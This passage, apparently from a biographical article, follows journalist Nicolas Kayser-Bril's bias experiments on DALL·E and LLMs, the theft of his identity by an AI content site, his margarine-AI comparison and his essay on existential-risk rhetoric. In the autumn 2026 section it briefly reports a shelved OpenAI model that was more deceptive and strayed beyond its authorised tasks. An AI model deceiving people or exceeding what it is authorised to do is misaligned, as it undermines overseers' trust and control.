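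The test also showed that DALL·E varied its output by rewriting users' instructions. Programmers could see the rewritten version through OpenAI's API, but ordinary users could not. DALL·E expanded a seven-word request for a candidate at dinner with his staff into a paragraph that gave him a Middle Eastern, a Hispanic, a Black and a South Asian companion. The evidence doesn't support the claim in the article's full headline that hiding biases in this way makes them worse. Kayser-Bril chose not to count stereotypes because software for guessing age, gender or race has its own biases. He also acknowledged that DALL·E could by then produce a scene with a Black doctor and white children, which it had failed to do months earlier.

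He also tried using a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, for research. The fellows had been researching people who fought back against automated systems, and he and Bellio wanted to know why such cases rarely made the news. They downloaded more than 30,000 articles on AI and algorithms that nine outlets published between 2013 and 2023, and labelled 150 by hand. They then used ChatGPT 3.5 to sort the rest.

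The attempt to classify newspaper articles with ChatGPT didn't work. In *How Not to*, Kayser-Bril (2024) blamed the poor quality of the newspaper database more than the LLM. The pair kept adding categories, and each addition made ChatGPT worse at applying the original two. They could not tell why it chose a label, and they had trouble agreeing on labels themselves, for example when an article described an AI apocalypse and then called it unlikely. One of the original categories was for articles that "gloated over the futuristic risks" of AI, which required the classifier to judge an author's attitude as well as the subject. A newer model would probably have followed the instructions better, but that category would still have been unclear.

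Kayser-Bril returned to LLMs in November 2025 to measure how similar they are. He asked models from OpenAI, xAI and Google for 200 dates in world history, repeating the request about 300 times, and collected more than 70,000 events. The models were bad at counting and returned between 49 and 850 dates. *Are all LLMs the same?* (Kayser-Bril, 2025) reported that two lists from ChatGPT shared 18% of their events on average, while a list from ChatGPT and one from Google's Gemini shared 14%. Switching to a competitor's model thus made little more difference than asking ChatGPT again.

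He did not ask people for the same lists, so it is unclear whether 14 dates in common is a lot. He was more interested in what the lists left out. The fall of Angkor never appeared, although the fall of Rome appeared hundreds of times. He attributed this to the worldview of Californian programmers, but the training texts could explain it just as well.

In February 2026 he tested four open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma 3, a model from the French company Mistral, and two from public research projects, France's Lucie and Poland's PLLuM. Chatbots tend to refuse to name the city with the most intelligent people, but many will choose between two cities. He asked about each pair twice and counted an answer only if the model gave it both times. Stockholm and Vienna came at or near the top for all four models, while Naples, Marseille and Sofia came at the bottom. The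 correlations between the models' rankings were between 0.47 and 0.77, where 1 would mean complete agreement and 0 none.

In *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, Kayser-Bril (2026) also asked the models for the most stupid cities, and only Gemma 3 tended to reverse its order. Lucie and PLLuM put Stockholm or Vienna near the top for almost any quality, and all four models ranked cities by an adjective he had made up. For at least two of the models, the ranking may therefore reflect a general preference for certain names more than any association with intelligence. He suspected that such preferences could harm job applicants from Naples, but acknowledged that this would need far more research. Submitting CVs that differ only in the city would be a more direct test.

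### A stolen name

In August 2025 Kayser-Bril found his photograph and biography above automatically generated news and horoscopes on ArchZine, an online magazine he had never heard of. He assumed that its Bulgarian owner wanted a real journalist's name so that Google News would accept the site. In *An AI slop farm stole my identity*, Kayser-Bril (2025) described how the false articles spread from Google News to his profile on Muck Rack, a directory that collects journalists' work automatically. ChatGPT's output then included the false claim that he worked for the site.

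Bing removed the articles from its search results. Google asked Kayser-Bril to prove that he did not work for ArchZine. Berlin's data protection authority passed his complaint to its Bulgarian counterpart, and he heard nothing more. ArchZine took his name off the profile only after lawyers in Paris wrote to its French office about criminal penalties, and it then used a lawyer's identity. The letter cost him about two weeks' pay at the minimum wage. He found nine other people whose names the site had taken, and many of those profiles were still online two months later.

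Kayser-Bril left AlgorithmWatch in 2026. He gives the year in his biographies on KI-Märchen and Gargant'IA, but neither the month nor a reason.

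## Food history, arguments about AI and independent newsletters (2021–2026)

While at AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril also wrote about the history of food. His book *Voracisme* (2021) is about racism and European food, and its title combines the French words for "voracious" and "racism". He then earned a doctorate at the University of Regensburg with a dissertation on the trade in vegetable fats in France and Germany, which Nomos published as *Spreading Race*.

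The dissertation is about artificial butter, now called margarine. The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès patented it in 1869 and made it from beef fat. Manufacturers later turned to palm, peanut and coconut oil, much of it from the colonies, as chemists learned to refine and harden plant oils.

### Artificial butter and artificial intelligence

In *What artificial butter tells us about Artificial Intelligence*, Kayser-Bril compared the two industries, starting with labour. Growers in the Global South who had few other ways to earn a living supplied the oils. People in the same countries, with equally few options, now write texts and label pictures for AI companies. This is a fair description of labelling, but labelling is only part of what goes into an LLM. Most of the training text came from books and websites, whose authors were often in rich countries and, unlike the growers, usually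 received nothing.

He also pointed out that both products are hard to tell from the original. A century ago, entrepreneurs sold machines to detect artificial butter, but they did not work. Universities now have a similar problem with AI-generated text. He later examined 11 court cases brought by students punished for using AI, and concluded in Gargant'IA that judges had no infallible way of recognising such text either.

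Germany got around the problem in 1897 by requiring manufacturers to add sesame oil to margarine, so that a simple chemical test could identify the margarine. The EU's AI Act similarly requires companies to mark generated text and images in a form that software can read, although users can remove the mark from a text by rewording it.

The comparison with margarine fails when an AI system does something new. Margarine could at best pass for butter, but AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Kayser-Bril called LLMs "bullshit generators" and added that people often expect bullshit from those who use them. That may be true of many school essays and office reports, but not of a proof that a computer has checked.

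His most interesting point is that people accept substitutes for lack of a better option. Almost everyone would have preferred real butter, he wrote, but artificial butter was cheaper. He cited surveys in which British teenagers turned to chatbots for psychological support and young Polish women asked ChatGPT for gynaecological advice. In his view, they did so because professionals were too far away, too expensive or not trustworthy enough. This is a better explanation than gullibility, and it suggests that banning such uses would leave people without help. But it doesn't cover people who choose a chatbot when they have other options, such as a programmer who could write the code unaided, or a teenager who may prefer a chatbot because it is private.

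The main difference he saw was political. Governments passed harsh laws against artificial butter and banned the name, and he jokingly proposed renaming AI "margAIrne". He wrote that France practically forbade the sale of margarine from 1897, but the French law was somewhat milder. It banned colouring margarine to look like butter and selling the two in the same shop, which made margarine harder to sell but not illegal.

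Such laws also protected dairy farmers from a cheaper competitor. By his own account, artificial butter gave millions of people an affordable and reliable source of fat, so the history gives as much reason to be wary of strict regulation as to support it.

### The essay on existential risk

Kayser-Bril makes his best-developed argument about the AI industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an essay from 17 April 2026. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The essay begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where they decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by arguing that more research was needed. Other industries copied them, and experts for Meta and YouTube were still using the argument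 in March 2026, in a trial over addictive design.

By contrast, he argued, AI executives draw attention to how dangerous their products could become. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but Kayser-Bril wrote that none of the executives among them observed it. Politicians were then discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Talk of future catastrophe made these problems look small and made the companies look like the only ones able to control their own systems.

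In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, according to the essay, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

Kayser-Bril mentioned that the executives might have a secret agreement, but his argument doesn't depend on one. He thought it more likely that they had simply seen how well the story worked, which gave them an incentive to tell it.

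The incentive existed. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the Act's high-risk category, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Kayser-Bril wrote that the executives relied more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts, but he did not discuss the technical arguments for the risk. His essay is about why companies talk about extinction and does not assess how likely extinction is.

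The moratorium is weak evidence for Kayser-Bril's case. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised the letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. Musk signed it and founded the AI company xAI the same month. That looks as duplicitous as Kayser-Bril suggests, but xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk went against the letter's purpose more clearly than its terms.

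The one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023 suits the argument better, because the heads of all three companies signed it. Another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published the statement, though Kayser-Bril said the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had published it. Hundreds of academics also signed it.

He also compared the letter to Musk's 2013 proposal for a hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules in tubes, which he said was meant to stop California's high-speed railway. Musk's biographer Ashlee Vance did report that Musk hoped the railway would be cancelled, but California began building it in 2015 despite the proposal.

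#### Were the warnings new?

Kayser-Bril wrote that official documents on AI risks, such as one from the US government in 2016 and one from the European Commission in 2021, never mentioned societal collapse. The White House's main 2016 report on AI, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, contradicts him. It describes machines that improve themselves until people can no longer control them, and names human extinction as the worst outcome. But it concludes that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy, so he was right about the priorities of the time. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act fits his description, since it dealt with safety and fundamental rights.

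The idea is also much older than the companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that machines would probably outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control eventually. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better ones. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its founding, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He had no AI product to protect from regulation at the time.

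Some of the best-known warnings since then have come from people with little to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, an academic and another of the field's most cited researchers, signed both letters. None of this proves that the danger is real, but it rules out the idea that executives invented it in 2023. They may still have taken up an existing worry when it became useful.

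#### Did they distract anyone?

The essay depends most on the premise that attention to future danger distracts from present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. However, the experiments measured public opinion after a few headlines, while Kayser-Bril was writing about politicians, who have time to pass only so many laws.

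His political example does little to support his argument. In the speech where she spoke of extinction, von der Leyen also urged the EU to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The version passed in 2024 was stricter than the 2021 proposal in one respect. It added obligations for general-purpose models, including a duty for the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks. Fear of future systems probably helped get those rules into the law.

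The strongest push against them came in November 2023 from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect European companies such as Mistral. Two years later, in November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, citing the need for simpler rules and competitiveness. Industry won concessions, but there is little sign that they resulted from talk of extinction.

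#### What the companies did in autumn 2026

Two decisions made after the essay appeared suggest that executives sometimes let concerns about danger cost them money, which they would have no reason to do if they only talked about danger to influence regulators. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. These were faults in a finished system, so the line between documented and future risks is less clear than it was in 2023.

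On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

The sacrifices were limited. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both companies also made the decision themselves, which fits Kayser-Bril's complaint that they want to be the ones in charge of the risk. His suspicion about their motives is compatible with these events, but the suggestion that they do not believe their own warnings is now harder to defend.

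#### AlgorithmWatch's own position

Seven months before the essay, AlgorithmWatch had published a more cautious version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they objected to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities, the sole focus of policy. They argued that treating AGI as inevitable presents a political choice as a fact everyone must adapt to.

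They mainly criticised longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. If a policymaker multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, the result outweighs any violation of people's rights today. Loi and colleagues also noted that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgements collected in surveys, unlike the observed frequencies of a coin toss.

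That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but not to assume that the probability is negligible. The case for worrying about extinction also does not depend on counting future generations, because a 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Loi and colleagues explained the companies' interest more fully than Kayser-Bril did. They argued that existential risk does not threaten current business models, because if AI stays under control the profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. They also described a route to catastrophe that longtermists tend to neglect, in which human rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any large threat. If they are right, someone worried about extinction has a reason to care about the harms Kayser-Bril investigates.

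### Gargant'IA and KI-Märchen

Since leaving AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril has published his arguments mainly in his own newsletters. The name of one, Gargant'IA, combines Rabelais's giant Gargantua with the French abbreviation for AI. Its stated aim is to investigate the giants of digital technology "from the 15th century to the present day". Its 21st issue appeared on 25 November 2026, so if it was weekly, it probably started in early July. There is also a podcast version.

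KI-Märchen, which means "AI fairy tales", was running by September 2026. He writes it with Waldemar Kesler, a former arts journalist and translator who edited most of AlgorithmWatch's publications for four years. Some articles appear in both languages. Each weekly issue takes about five minutes to read and contains an article, a press review and a summary of a scientific paper. Neither newsletter tracks its readers, and neither home page names a funder.

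Gargant'IA is meant to counter the feeling of powerlessness that constant announcements about AI can produce. It uses academic research to place them in a longer history. In September 2026 Kayser-Bril compared the heads of AI companies with 18th-century charlatans, and the German version drew on Grete De Francesco, who wrote about charlatans in the 1930s. According to Gargant'IA, the difference is that today's charlatans have the support of the authorities. That contrast is doubtful, because many charlatans in early modern Europe sold their remedies under an official licence.

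KI-Märchen aims to compare the industry's promises with reality, but it also makes some large claims. On the home page, Kayser-Bril and Kesler write that all the signs point to a decline in people's ability to think when they use AI. The evidence on learning is more mixed. A Stanford review that *Education Week* described in November 2026 found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect among 1,686 papers. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

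Kayser-Bril still collects his own data. For a November issue, he analysed 603 articles about AI published in September and October by 16 French- and German-language media outlets. The female figure they cited most often was Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress. Counting names is a good way to measure how rarely journalists quote women on AI. It is also much easier than sorting newspaper articles by their attitude to AI, which he had tried to do with ChatGPT.

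### Money, work and the left

In October 2026 Gargant'IA reported that AI speculators were showing signs of fatigue and predicted a crash in 2027. It said governments would have to choose how to prevent or manage the crash. Company accounts partly support this view, but they also show real demand. *Fortune* reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million and had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, roughly 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

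The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in a report that Reuters covered in November. A crash is therefore plausible even if people keep using the products, but none of these figures indicates when it would happen.

Kayser-Bril has argued that AI redefines work more than it replaces it. He considers the fear of losing a job justified, but thinks that framing the problem this way already helps technology companies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement in the United States, which fits his view. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent below that of their peers, so AI may be replacing work more than redefining it for people starting their careers.

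He criticises the left for winning elections without using them to restrain AI. On 11 November he wrote that parties opposed to Donald Trump's movement had been winning for a year, but that their programmes only went along with the spread of AI. A week later Gargant'IA revealed that several members of La France Insoumise, a French left-wing party, had warned its leadership that AI was unpopular. These members wanted less AI in the party's programme but did not share the more radical criticism of technology.

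American voters gave them some support on 3 November, siding against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. But those votes were about electricity bills, water and pollution, and people can oppose a data centre in their town while using a chatbot every day. A party that campaigned against AI itself might find fewer supporters than the results suggest.

### Surveillance cameras and black boxes

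At AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril had already investigated police use of computer vision, software that analyses images. He reported in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* that at least 11 local police forces in Europe connected surveillance cameras to such software. In cities such as Warsaw, Mannheim and Toulouse, the software was supposed to detect anything from driving in a bus lane to theft, assault or the formation of an aggressive group.

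On 30 September 2026, he published a series of experiments on an AI model widely used in video surveillance. He concluded in Gargant'IA that it had serious problems with women, people of colour and men with beards. The finding about beards points to errors that a check limited to gender and skin colour would miss. Faults in a model alone do not show how often the police stop the wrong person, which also depends on the cameras, the alarm threshold and the officers who respond.

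In the issue of 25 November, Kayser-Bril rejected politicians' frequent proposal to make such systems "explainable" so that people can trust them. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the argument at length and calls it a very good clarification. Kayser-Bril starts from a dilemma that the American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin described in 2019. A black box whose explanations are always correct is no longer a black box, but if the explanations are sometimes wrong, nobody can rely on them.

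Kayser-Bril added that some specialists have responded by studying users' psychology to redesign black boxes so that they inspire trust, which he considers very different from making them trustworthy.

He proposes using interpretable models instead, which have so few criteria that a person can follow the whole decision. Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. Kayser-Bril wants lawmakers to require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. According to Guillaud, Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a few rules they can apply in their head.

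The proposal makes most sense for decisions based on a small table of facts, such as those about loans, benefits or bail. It makes less sense for chatbots, because there is no short list of rules that could replace them. Even where a simple model could work, someone would first have to build it to show that it performs equally well, and a company selling a complicated one has no reason to do so. Rudin therefore suggested making companies report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task.

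The dilemma is also too strict, because an explanation can be incomplete and still be correct. Google's software stopped labelling a thermometer "gun" once a light overlay covered the dark-skinned hand holding it. That comparison correctly explained part of the software's behaviour, even though its inner workings remained hidden.
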